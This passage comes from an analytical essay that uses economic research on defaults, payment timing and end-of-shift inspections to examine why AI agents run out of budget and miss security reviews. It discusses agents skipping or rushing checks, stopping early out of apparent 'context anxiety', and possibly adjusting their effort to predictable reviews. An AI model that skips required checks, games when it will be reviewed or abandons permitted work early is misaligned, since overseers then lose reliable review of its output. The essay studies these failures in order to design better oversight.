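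The Great Depression was partly an exception. Milton Friedman called the Bank of the United States, which collapsed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank" that a run had brought down. Later historians disputed this, citing its heavy real-estate lending and fraud that hid its weakness. But at the height of the Depression, more banks failed than their earlier finances can explain, so panic may have done more harm than in other periods.

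### Mortgages

A borrower whose home is worth less than the mortgage on it has negative equity, or is "underwater". In a strategic default, an underwater borrower who can afford the payments stops making them because the home isn't worth the debt. In a cash-flow default, the borrower stops paying because of an event such as a job loss, an illness or a divorce. A double-trigger default requires both an event like these, which makes the payments unaffordable, and negative equity, which means that selling the home wouldn't clear the debt.

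Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 70% of defaults in the 2008 crisis were strategic. Most lacked data on what had happened to the borrowers, and a default with no recorded misfortune looks strategic. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) compared underwater borrowers with borrowers who had positive equity and so had no reason to default strategically. Some borrowers with positive equity default anyway, because selling a home takes time and people without jobs often can't borrow against one. Ganong and Noel therefore assumed that a negative life event caused every default in this group. They used the fall in these borrowers' incomes before default as a benchmark for underwater borrowers, whose reasons for defaulting they did not know.

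To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose income falls by 20% before default among borrowers with positive equity and doesn't fall among underwater borrowers who keep paying. If income also fell by 20% among underwater defaulters, none of their defaults would be strategic, and if it didn't fall, all of them would be. If it fell by 18.8%, which is 94% of the 20% fall, 6% of their defaults would be strategic.

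Ganong and Noel used the mortgage and bank records of 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase customers to study why underwater borrowers default. They found that negative equity alone caused 6% of these defaults. To divide up the other 94%, they estimated how much negative equity raises default, using regional differences in how strongly house prices rise and fall. Life events alone caused 70% of the defaults, and life events together with negative equity caused 24%. Preventing the life events would have prevented 94% of the defaults, while removing the negative equity would have prevented 30%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either change would prevent the double-trigger defaults, which require both causes.

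The borrowers in the 70% would have defaulted even with positive equity, so negative equity was not a necessary cause of their defaults. But not all of these defaults were liquidity failures in the sense that applies to agents. The borrowers were underwater, and someone who loses a job for years may never be able to repay the loan on any schedule.

*What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) reached similar conclusions by linking loan records to a survey that asked borrowers directly about their misfortunes. Nearly all defaulters reported at least one event that had left them short of money. About a third of defaults followed events other than a loss of income, such as a large expense, which income data would probably miss. Only 52% of the people who lost their homes to foreclosure owed more than a sale would have raised after selling costs.

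Low finds a somewhat larger role for negative equity, with cash-flow and double-trigger defaults about equally common. Most of the defaults in that study happened between 2014 and 2018, when fewer borrowers were underwater than in the crisis. Borrowers may also prefer to report bad luck rather than a deliberate decision to stop paying, but Ganong and Noel's bank records do not depend on what borrowers report, and they also show very little strategic default.

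### Lower payments or less debt

If a lack of cash causes defaults, lowering payments should prevent them even when the borrower still owes the same total. If a lack of value causes them, forgiving debt should prevent them even when current payments stay the same. Ganong and Noel (2018) tested both predictions in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, using American mortgages that lenders modified after the crisis.

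One study compared underwater borrowers in a federal program who all received the same kind of payment cut for five years. Some also had part of their debt forgiven, depending on a formula that estimated which option was better for investors. Borrowers just on one side of the formula's cutoff had $30,000 more forgiven on average than those just on the other, but defaulted at the same rate.

The other comparison used the program's eligibility rule. Borrowers who narrowly missed qualifying got private modifications instead, which cut their payments by an extra 18 percentage points. Lenders did this mostly by giving them longer to repay, so the total value of what they owed barely changed. Their default rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 32%.

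The forgiveness generally left borrowers owing more than their homes were worth, so they still couldn't sell at a profit or borrow against the home, and the benefit was years away. The result therefore doesn't show that forgiveness large enough to give them usable equity would fail.

Savings also seem to help. Bhagat and Benoit (2018), in *Examining the Relationships between Mortgage Default, Income Shocks, and Financial Buffers*, found that homeowners with more cash in the bank went longer before defaulting after they lost income, and defaulted less at every income level. This lends some support to giving agents a reserve, though people who save may also be more careful in other ways.

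Dobbie and Song (2019), in *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress*, found the opposite in an experiment with 78,438 credit-card borrowers who had asked a credit-counseling organization for help. The organization offered some of them, chosen at random, a repayment plan with lower monthly payments and larger write-downs of interest and late fees. The write-downs took effect only at the end of the plan, three to five years later.

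Card companies offered different mixes of interest write-downs and payment cuts, which let Dobbie and Song estimate the effect of each separately. The largest interest write-down raised the share of people who completed the plan by 2.7 percentage points, from 14.3%. The largest payment cut raised it by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and the cut may have made bankruptcy more likely.

At least 85% of the benefit of the write-downs came from decisions that borrowers made before the write-downs took effect. They kept paying because they knew they would owe less later. The lower payments lengthened the average plan by four months, so borrowers had more time in which they might lose a job before finishing. Dobbie and Song think this added risk cancelled out the benefit of easier payments.

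The experiment is weaker evidence against liquidity than its headline result suggests. It randomized who got the better offer, but the mix of relief depended on which cards people already had. The estimated benefit of easier payments, before subtracting the harm from longer plans, is also very imprecise and could be as large as 3.6 percentage points. Dobbie and Song warn against applying their findings to mortgages. Ganong and Noel add that when the debt relief in the two studies is scaled to the same size, the credit-card effect lies within the margin of error of their own estimate.

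*Forbearance vs. Interest Rates* (Aydin, 2022) offers a way to reconcile the two studies. At a bank in Turkey, Aydin randomly varied the terms on which borrowers who had fallen behind could refinance unsecured loans, keeping the amount they owed the same. Some could postpone repaying principal for three months, and some got a larger cut in their interest rate. Postponement prevented one in three defaults in the first month, but its effect disappeared when the three months ended. The rate cuts prevented defaults from the start and continued to do so, although they lowered current payments only about half as much as postponement did.

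Aydin estimates that an extra dollar of future payments increased defaults about as much as an extra 30 cents due now. People with almost nothing in their accounts responded more to current payments, while people with some cash responded more to future ones. Underwater homeowners in distress resemble the first group and credit-card borrowers who seek help early resemble the second, which would explain why the American studies disagree.

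Agents might differ in the same way. An agent that is nearly out of tokens can respond only to how many the next step needs, while one with plenty left can look ahead and give up on a task that needs more than it has, as Claude may do. An agent that stops early with tokens to spare could therefore be responding to insolvency. Whether a later due date would help is a separate question, which economists have studied by changing when a payment falls due.

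### Why the trigger need not be the cause

A Federal Reserve report from 1936, which Correia and colleagues quote, called the loss of cash the immediate cause of most bank closures but "not the fundamental or underlying cause". The report argued that almost any bank can lose cash, but only a bank with good assets can replace it by selling those assets or borrowing against them.

Suppose two banks each have deposits of 90 and cash of 10, and customers ask for 15 on the same morning. The first bank has loans that will pay 100, so another bank lends it the missing 5 and it stays open. The second has loans that will pay only 70, so nobody who looks at its books will lend to it, and it closes. The withdrawals explain why the second bank closed that morning. But it couldn't borrow because its loans were bad, and for the same reason a gift of 5 in cash would only have delayed its failure.

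Correia and colleagues identified over 4,000 runs on US banks in newspapers from 1863 to 1934. Some of the runs were on strong banks, but these rarely failed. Their owners put in more money, other banks lent to them, or the banks delivered cash by the truckload to calm the crowd. In the worst cases, they suspended withdrawals while examiners checked the books, and reopened if they were solvent. In Chicago's 1932 banking panic, both solvent and insolvent banks faced runs, but only insolvent ones failed.

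Solvent banks therefore make up a low share of the failures partly because rescues kept some of them open. During the Depression, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously to banks in trouble, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did not. Banks in Atlanta's territory suspended business significantly less often than those in St. Louis's, particularly in the panic of 1930.

One bank's lack of cash can also make another bank insolvent. In a three-bank simulation in *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems*, one bank ran out of cash and defaulted, and the losses left a second insolvent. Something similar could happen if one agent runs out of tokens before delivering its work and another has to redo that work from its own budget.

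An agent that reaches a hard stop has none of the options that saved solvent banks, unless its operator has arranged for a pause or an extension. Liquidity failures could therefore make up a larger share of failures among such agents than the 8% to 22% among banks, though this is an inference from banking, not a measurement of agents.

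## What changes when a payment or a check comes due

A researcher testing whether timing alone can cause a default has to change when a payment falls due but not its size. No study does this perfectly, but several come close because a government schedule, an old loan contract or a random draw set the date. The date mattered in all of them, though more time did not always help. Borrowers in India given two months before their first repayment defaulted more than four times as often as those who started repaying after two weeks.

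### Bills that come long after payday

The US Social Security Administration pays about 28 million people on the second, third or fourth Wednesday of the month, depending on the day of the month they were born. *When Is It Hard to Make Ends Meet?* (Baugh, Leary and Wang, 2017) used this rule as a natural experiment. People don't choose their birthdays, so the three groups should differ only in when their money arrives, and their benefits were almost the same size. The main data came from 33,825 households that had linked their bank accounts to a budgeting service.

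Many large bills fall due around the start of the month. Someone whose benefits arrive on the fourth Wednesday can pay those bills within days, while someone paid on the second Wednesday has to hold on to the money for weeks. The study counted overdrafts, bounced checks and payday loans (small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday) as shortfalls, and the fourth-Wednesday group had significantly fewer of them.

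Baugh and colleagues then measured how many days passed between each household's payday and its credit card, mortgage and car payments, giving larger bills more weight. An extra week raised the number of bounced checks by 34%, from a base of about 2 per 1,000 households per day. The estimated increases in overdrafts (10%) and online payday loans (47%) were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The 34% is itself partly an extrapolation, because many bills fall due in the middle of the month and the average gap therefore differed by only 2.7 days between the second-Wednesday and fourth-Wednesday groups.

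Households could have asked to move their due dates, but few seem to have done so. The two groups' paydays were two weeks apart, but their bills fell due only about a day apart on average.

The payment schedule provides another natural experiment, because about four months a year have five Wednesdays, which stretches the wait for the next payment from 28 days to 35. On any given day of a long wait, households were 5% more likely to overdraw their accounts, and Social Security recipients were 31% more likely to take out a storefront payday loan. The long months are predictable, and they don't change the year's total benefits. But the same payment has to cover an extra week of food, which leaves 20% less per day. The problem is one of timing over a year, but within a long pay period it is partly a lack of money.

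Why the money runs short is less clear. The Center for Retirement Research's *Timing of Social Security Checks is Key*, a summary of the research, suggests that people spend their benefits soon after receiving them and then can't cover the next month's bills. *Effects of Income Payment Timing on Financial Shortfalls* also finds that shortfalls become more likely later in the pay cycle, but attributes this partly to consumption rising over the cycle. Under either account, a bill due right after payday is paid before the money is spent on other things.

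Electricity bills show a similar pattern, though the evidence that timing causes it is weaker. *The Impact of Bill Receipt Timing Among Low-Income and Aged Households* (Barrage, Chin and colleagues, 2020) studied three years of accounts at a utility in New England, in a state that pays food benefits on the first of the month. In neighborhoods with below-average incomes, 10.9% of customers whose bills usually arrived at other times of the month lost their power within two years, compared with about 4% of those whose bills arrived within a day of the first, a 64% lower rate. The difference nearly vanished in high-income neighborhoods, as one would expect if a shortage of cash caused it.

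The rest of the pattern fits that explanation less well. Late payment was lower only for bills that arrived within a day of the first, at 15% to 17%. At every other distance it was between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend, but if cash runs down over the month, a bill that arrives three days from the first should cause less trouble than one that arrives two weeks from it. Food benefits can't pay for electricity, so they could help only by freeing up other money. The study also measured when bills arrived, not when they were due, and a bill that arrives with the month's money may get more attention. The utility set its dates by where customers lived and when they opened their accounts, not at random, and the paper is a preliminary draft that calls for a randomized trial.

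### Debt that matured in a crisis

Companies often borrow for many years and expect to replace a loan with a new one when it matures. In August 2007 credit suddenly became scarce. Some firms had large debts due just afterwards, under contracts they had signed long before the crisis, while others had years left to repay.

*Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis* (Almeida, Campello and colleagues, 2012) compares changes in investment at firms whose long-term debt largely matured right after the third quarter of 2007 with changes at matched firms that were otherwise similar. The firms with maturing debt cut quarterly investment by 2.5 percentage points of capital more than the matched firms did. For a firm with $100 million of capital, that is an additional cut of $2.5 million a quarter.

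The outcome measured here is investment, not default. A firm can cut investment and use the cash to repay its lenders on time, so counting only missed payments could have made the maturity date seem hardly to matter. Similarly, an agent might cut its work short to complete a required check.

An early maturity may also have raised the total cost of a firm's debt, as well as changing when a payment was due. A firm that had to borrow again during the crisis probably paid more for the new loan, if it could get one. Matching also can't account for unrecorded differences between the firms.

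### Two months before the first repayment

Field, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, randomized when the first loan payment came due. A lender in Kolkata made loans of about $90 to $225 to 845 women in 169 groups of five. In 85 randomly chosen groups, the women had to start repaying after two weeks, as microfinance lenders usually require. In the other 84, they had to start after two months. All of them then repaid every two weeks for 44 weeks, and the total interest was the same under both schedules.

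The women who had two months before their first payment invested about 6% more in their businesses and were more than twice as likely to start a new one. Nearly three years later, their weekly profits were 41% higher. But they also defaulted more. A year after the final payment was due, nearly 8% of them had still not repaid in full, compared with 1.7% of the women on the usual schedule.

The likely reason is that early payments force borrowers to keep some of the loan in cash. A sari seller and a tailor told the researchers that they had saved part of an earlier loan for the first few installments, and that the two months let them invest the whole amount. But stock is hard to turn back into cash. Sari sellers expected to recover only about 34% of the value of their materials if they had to sell within a day, and tailors expected 10%.

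Field and colleagues use a simple model to explain how one change can raise both profits and defaults. Suppose a woman borrows 100 and can make an investment that requires at least 90. If she has to repay 20 early on, she can invest at most 80, so the opportunity is out of reach. If the whole 100 is due at the end, she can invest all of it. Say the investment pays 130 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, and that defaulting would harm her as much as losing 100. Her average gain is

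$$0.9 \times 30 - 0.1 \times 100 = 17$$

so she invests, and one time in ten she defaults. She owes 100 under both schedules.

Another possible explanation is that two months without payments weakened the women's habit of paying. Field and colleagues doubt this, because women on both schedules were equally likely to make the first payment and to repay at least half of the loan. The later start did not cause more businesses to close, either. Over three years, 31.4% of the women with the later start closed a business, compared with 38.6% of the others.

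The later start also lengthened the loan from 44 weeks to 55, which left more time for an illness or a bad season to interrupt repayment. This could account for some of the increase in defaults. The loan also became slightly cheaper, because borrowers paid the same interest over a longer period, but the lower cost should have reduced defaults if it had any effect.

The borrowers gained from the later date, while the lender bore much of the risk. Field and colleagues calculated that if existing clients could choose between the two kinds of loan, the lender would need to charge 37% interest on loans with a two-month wait, compared with 17.5% on ordinary ones, to break even. If the wait also made borrowers somewhat less careful, or attracted riskier ones, no interest rate would let the lender break even on both. An operator who lets an agent postpone a safety check is in a similar position to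 the lender. The agent may produce better work, but the operator suffers the consequences if nobody checks it.

### Checks late in the working day

People who carry out checks near the end of a shift may do them badly because they are tired or short of time. Rest, or a colleague who has just started work, would help with tiredness. An earlier check or a longer shift would help with a lack of time, though a longer shift would make the tiredness worse.

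In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) tracked 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through 13.7 million occasions when they should have washed their hands. The share of occasions when they did fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, although washing takes no longer at the end of a shift than at the start. It fell further when the work was more intense, which could mean that busy caregivers were more tired or that they had less time. But caregivers also washed their hands more often after a longer break between shifts, which points to fatigue because a longer break adds no time to the next shift.

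Dai and colleagues found that caregivers washed their hands when required about 43% of the time in the first hour of a shift and 35% in the last. They therefore missed 57 of every 100 required washes in the first hour and 65 in the last, so the long shift accounts for about 8 of the 65. Estimating that share requires the rates from both hours.

Data from food-safety inspections can separate the effects of fatigue from those of a lack of time. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analyzed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by local health departments. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, which Ibanez and Toffel attribute to fatigue. They found that the decline was not explained by inspectors leaving cleaner places until later. When an inspection was likely to run past the inspector's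 usual finishing time, inspectors recorded 5.07% fewer violations. If these effects compound, the fourth inspection of the day would record about 9% fewer violations than the first, and about 14% fewer if it was also likely to run late.

The final version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), confirmed both effects. It also found that after visiting a place with worse violations, inspectors were stricter on the next check. A comparison of early and late checks therefore has to allow for what the inspector saw in between.

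The inspectors could have stayed late. The restaurant still got an inspection and a report, but the report listed fewer problems. Auditors use the term "premature sign-off" for a more blatant version of this, in which someone records a required step as complete without finishing it. In both cases the paperwork looks much the same as it would after a proper check.

A shortage of time can also lead people to use more of another resource. David Chan found that emergency-department physicians near the end of a shift accepted fewer patients, spent less time on each one and incurred higher costs. In the hour after their normal finishing time, they were willing to spend hospital resources worth eight times their market wage to protect their free time. The effects also varied with how much a shift overlapped with the next one. Fatigue alone doesn't explain that, since a physician eight hours into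 a shift should be about as tired whether or not a colleague has arrived.

A known date can affect behavior even when nobody is tired or short of time. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a study of US nursing homes, found that homes reduced effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. Making inspections less predictable would raise effort as much as making them 10% more frequent would. If an agent adjusts its work to an expected review, moving the review could change the quality of the work without changing the budget left for checking it.

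### What should carry over to agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their results to agents is reasoning by analogy. The Social Security results should apply best to an agent that receives its whole token budget at the start, because a security review when it submits its work resembles a mortgage payment due weeks after the money arrived. The similarity holds only if the agent spends some of its tokens on optional work.

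The Kolkata experiment supports the same conclusion. A coding agent whose review is due at the end can put all of its tokens into the feature first, and might write better code but miss more reviews. An early review would force it to hold some tokens back, just as an early installment makes a borrower hold back money. The agent has the same incentive as the borrowers to commit everything to the work, but it can't earn back the tokens it spends, whereas they may earn back their money by selling saris.

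The crisis result should reverse for an agent that receives no top-ups. Firms whose debt matured later did better because they could wait for credit to recover or earn more before repaying. An agent without top-ups has nothing to wait for, so a later due date only gives it more time to spend what it has. For the same reason, it should not get the short-lived benefit that postponing payments had in Aydin's Turkish experiment. If an agent does receive top-ups, the safest time for a check would be just after a top-up arrives.

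A lack of time should also affect agents that work under a time limit, and a hard stop could make the effect worse, because an agent can't stay late as an inspector can. A model doesn't get tired, but its accuracy can fall as its context grows. A reviewer that starts with an empty context might therefore help, as a longer break helped hospital staff, while a larger budget would not.

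## How agents run out of budget and whether they see it coming

An agent can usually continue after its context window fills up, but usually not after it reaches its last permitted step. Whether a check due late in the task still happens depends on the kind of limit and on whether the agent foresaw it early enough to reserve some budget. Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens a task needs and to notice the shortage late. Some models instead stop while they still have plenty of budget left.

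### What happens at each limit

| Limit | What usually happens there | What can relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The software shortens the history, or the run fails | Summarizing, deleting old material, or a fresh agent with notes |
| Length of one response | The text breaks off partway | Another request |
| Tokens or money for the whole run | The run ends or pauses | A larger cap |
| Time | The run ends | An extension |
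| Steps | The run ends, often without a final answer | A higher limit |

A full context window is the easiest shortage to relieve. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes software that deletes old search results and file contents as the window fills. In the company's 100-turn web search test, agents with this software finished searches that would otherwise have run out of room, and used 84% fewer tokens. This is an unusually clear liquidity problem because the material for such a search fits in the window piece by piece but not all at once.

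Summarizing helps only if the summary keeps what the agent will need later. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on a test of difficult web searches whatever its summarizing budget, though later models are better at choosing what to keep. A poor summary could also drop the instruction to run a security review, and the agent would then miss the review with plenty of tokens left.

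Another remedy is a reset, in which the software clears the window and starts a fresh agent with written notes on what its predecessor did and what comes next. Resets free space in the window but use more of two other limited resources. In an account of building long-running coding agents, Anthropic warns that they take extra tokens and time.

A cap on tokens or money is different because the agent cannot restore what it has used. Avilla points out that nothing naturally stops an unattended agent from using more, and it may keep fetching pages or retrying an unreliable test until morning. Only the operator can provide more, as Avilla did by raising the cap.

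In Docker's tools, an agent shares its budget with any helpers it delegates work to, so a helper can use up the tokens that the main agent needed for a review. The software keeps its running totals only in memory, so restarting the server, even for an unrelated reason, gives a resumed conversation a fresh budget.

Hard stops are easy to count. Anthropic's software for building agents ends each run with a message that shows whether the task succeeded or hit a limit, but no similar message appears when an agent skips a check.

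### Overruns in practice

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents used more tokens or money than their users intended. The cases come from public bug reports on 21 software projects. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the software got stuck in a loop of summarizing the conversation, a step meant to free up space in a full context window. Another user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges, the largest loss in the collection. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call to a model.

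Retry loops were the most common mechanism, accounting for 27 of 110 entries. The 110 comprise the 63 confirmed cases and 47 other entries, such as requests for a missing spending cap. A loop that costs 5 cents per attempt and retries every ten seconds would cost $18 an hour. Khan treats the categories as exploratory because two people who independently sorted the entries reached only moderate agreement.

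The collection can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and bug reports that mentioned costs, which excluded agents that stayed within budget. Khan also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without those search terms and found relevant reports in 12 of them. So the problem isn't confined to a few badly built projects, but the share of projects with at least one report doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend.

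Many of these agents never ran short, because they had no working cap and their owners paid for what they used. Under a hard cap, the same retry loop would have used up the tokens meant for a final review. If the job would have fit the budget without the loop, running out would be a liquidity failure caused by overspending.

A step limit can also fail to protect a budget, because it caps the number of calls to a model but not their cost. When Khan tested three frameworks that relied on step limits, spending on the wordier models reached more than ten times the intended cap of about half a cent. Tools that tracked spending did better, but they checked it only after each call returned, so they let one call too many go through.

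Agents that share a budget can also overspend it even when each job fits the remaining balance. If two agents both see 2,000 tokens left and each starts a job that needs 1,500, together they overspend by 1,000. In Khan's reproduction of this problem, agents overspent an unprotected shared budget in all 30 runs, but never overspent in versions that properly controlled access to the balance. A reserve for checks needs the same protection if several agents can draw on it.

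### Would a larger budget have helped?

*Agent in a Bottle* comes closest to separating a lack of budget from a lack of ability. Ten models attempted three tasks twice each, for 60 runs in total. Every task required the agent to give an answer for each of millions of items, such as a shopper's search paired with a product, within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Running the model on each item separately would have used far more than that, so the agent had to build something more efficient, such as a program or a small specialized model.

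The agents could check their remaining tokens and time at any point, and they were told that the run would end when either ran out. The software still stopped 21 runs at the token limit, and 8 of those had not delivered the required file of answers. Four of the 8 were by GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In one run, it mentioned in its reasoning that it was monitoring the budget. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the tokens soon ran out.

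The researchers repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but without the stop. They compared each run's score with how well the same model did when it answered a sample of items one at a time. With the stop in place, 48 of the 60 runs scored below the uncertainty range around that baseline. When the repeated runs replaced the stopped ones, 47 did.

However, a few averages rose a lot. In the table, 1 is a perfect score on every task, and guessing scores 0.5 on detecting AI-written text.

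| Model | Task | With the stop | Without it | Share of one-at-a-time score without the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Anthropic's Opus 5 provides a rare real case in which one can tell which kind of failure occurred. Its two original runs at detecting AI-written text averaged 0.713. One scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.5, which is also the score for delivering nothing. The successful run shows that the task could be done within 5 million tokens. The failed run was therefore a liquidity failure through overspending, at least if handing in the answers counts as the obligation that fell due. Handing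 in answers isn't an oversight check, but an agent with no tokens left to do it would have missed a final check too.

GPT 5.6 Sol is harder to classify because its two runs at the same task averaged no better than guessing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.822 with the same allowance, so at least one agent could do the task within it. If we count only plans that GPT 5.6 Sol could have carried out, the evidence is consistent with either insolvency or overspending.

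The comparison probably overstates how much the stop mattered. Only agents that had hit the limit got a second attempt, and some would have done better the second time even with the stop in place, as Opus 5's two original runs suggest. Repeating the 21 runs with the stop in place would have shown how much of the improvement came from luck.

The other 39 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete, and some of these were very poor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of items, saw the first 49 lines, and overlooked a notice that the display had cut off the rest. It answered 49 items and finished with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left. In two runs, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a small model extract product details without training it for the task. Those runs scored 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 when Sonnet 5 answered items itself. One of the two used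 4.68 million tokens and the other 1 million. A larger budget or a different due date would not have addressed these mistakes.

### Asking agents how much more they need

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can foresee a shortage. They first let five models work without a cap and recorded how much each turn used. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching for information, fixed software bugs and managed a simulated warehouse. Then, for every turn before the last in each run, the researchers showed the same model the run so far and a summary of what it had used, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

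The recorded run supplied the right answer. If the whole run used $C_T$ and the agent had used $C_k$ by turn $k$, it still needed

$$R_k = C_T - C_k$$

Suppose a successful run used 2,000 tokens in total and 1,200 by its third turn, so that it needed 800 more. A forecast of 700 to 900 would be correct, while 300 to 600 would be too optimistic and 1,000 to 1,400 too pessimistic. A model could always be correct by giving an enormous range, so the score for a correct forecast falls with its width:

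$$1 - \frac{\text{width of the range}}{R_k} = 1 - \frac{200}{800} = 0.75$$

A range wider than $R_k$ itself scores zero, as does one that misses the right answer.

Because the models were asked for their forecasts afterwards, forecasting didn't use any of the tokens they were predicting. But they never had to act on those forecasts, so the experiment measures only whether they could foresee a shortage and doesn't show how they would have responded.

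In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. Models that were weaker on a task made more optimistic forecasts. Skill at a task was also a poor guide to skill at forecasting it. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its forecast ranges contained the true figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.1% correctly, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true figure.

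The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth. A coding agent with a 100,000-token budget and a 19,000-token review ahead would have 20,000 tokens left at the start of that last fifth. It could still do the review if it stopped other work immediately, but it would then have only 1,000 tokens to fix what the review found.

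Ending each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved many tokens but lost a few successes. The models that would have saved the most tokens weren't always the best at judging whether a run would succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved 64% of the tokens in its failed runs, but it gave a false alarm 6.6% of the times it faced a run that would succeed. Opus 4.7 would have saved 28%, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

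These savings are compatible with the finding that alarms come late, because the two results measure different things. An alarm in the last fifth of a run can save at most a fifth of its tokens, but the stopping rule can act earlier. It ends a run the first time the model answers that the task isn't feasible, even if the model would have answered differently a turn later. Even when 70% of answers are "feasible", up to 30% are "not feasible", and any of these can trigger the rule. Some failing runs therefore end early, while others never trigger an alarm. With Opus 4.7, the rule stopped only 62 of 169 failed runs.

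A simple calculation can sometimes replace the model's judgment. In the warehouse, where every run lasted 12 turns, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a projection that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. If an agent had spent $400 after 4 turns, the projection was that it would need another $800. This often predicted costs about as well as the models did, though the models were usually better at predicting how much warehouse space they would use. An operator could run such a projection in software with little computation, but it requires the total number of turns, which most agents don't know in advance.

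Training can improve forecasting, but the improvement carries over poorly between tasks. A small model learned to tell feasible puzzles from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Its forecast ranges were harder to improve, and even after further training only 47% contained the right figure. When models trained on one task made forecasts for another, they kept only 17% to 36% of their score. An agent that has learned to budget for puzzles may be poor at predicting how many tokens a security review will use.

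### Misjudging what is left

To judge whether it can finish, an agent has to compare the budget the task still needs with the budget it has left. Lin and colleagues gave the models a summary of their usage, so the optimism the study found concerns what the task needs. An agent can also misjudge how much budget it has left.

Suppose an agent has 40,000 tokens left and needs 30,000 for the rest of its work and a review. If it thinks it needs only 15,000, it may spend tokens on extras and have too few left for the review. If it knows what it needs but thinks it has only 10,000 left, it may rush the work and skip the review, even though it has enough for both. The review goes undone in both cases, but a larger budget might help only in the first. In the second, the agent just needs an accurate count of its remaining tokens.

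The best-known case of stopping too soon involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for changes in how that model behaved near its token limits. The term describes only behavior, not feelings. Anthropic also saw Sonnet 4.5 begin to wrap up prematurely as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. If a model places that limit too close, it underestimates how many tokens it has left.

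Summarizing the conversation gave the model more room but didn't solve the problem, so a shortage of room alone can't explain the behavior. Anthropic had to use resets, which started a fresh agent with an empty context window. The behavior largely disappeared in Anthropic's next large model, Opus 4.5, and the company dropped the resets.

Software can also give the model a false count. Anthropic warns programmers about this in its instructions for task budgets, the running countdowns that its models see. If a program resends the whole conversation each turn and also lowers the remaining figure itself, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up early. The count can also end up too high after the software summarizes an agent's history. If the agent has used 60,000 of 100,000 tokens by then, the countdown restarts at 100,000 unless the program passes on the true figure, and the agent may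 plan a review that it can't complete.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied premature stopping more systematically. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which took up to 4,095 moves to solve. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits. Other models checked each response for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the solver's capacity. The share of failed attempts with such statements ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, so a model that wraps up long sessions early doesn't necessarily give up on a long puzzle.

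After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens its answer had taken. Models whose output had included such concerns overestimated the number by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by about 19%. A model that overestimates how much it has used will underestimate how much it has left if it is given its total budget. For example, if it had used 50,000 of 100,000 tokens, a 24% overestimate would put the remainder at 38,000 instead of 50,000.

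Responses that voiced concern about limits were also 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct, after accounting for the model and the number of disks. Correct ones were 54% longer. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that voicing concern leads models not to make a real attempt. But among incorrect answers, those that voiced concern used more tokens than those that didn't, which doesn't fit well with giving up at once. Some models may have voiced concern about a puzzle's length because they were already struggling with it.

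A training experiment partly supports both readings. The researchers trained a smaller model on solutions that contained no such statements. On five-disk puzzles, it voiced concern less than half as often as before, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. On seven-disk puzzles, the frequency of voiced concern fell by nearly half, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two. Most of the seven-disk failures evidently came from a lack of ability, regardless of what the model had written about its limits.

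### How models behave in 2026

Newer models differ considerably in how they respond as their context window fills. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 90 questions about US government finances that required searching through long documents. In one arrangement, software summarized the history when the window was 80% full. In the other, the model received information on how full the window was and a warning near the limit, and it chose what to summarize.

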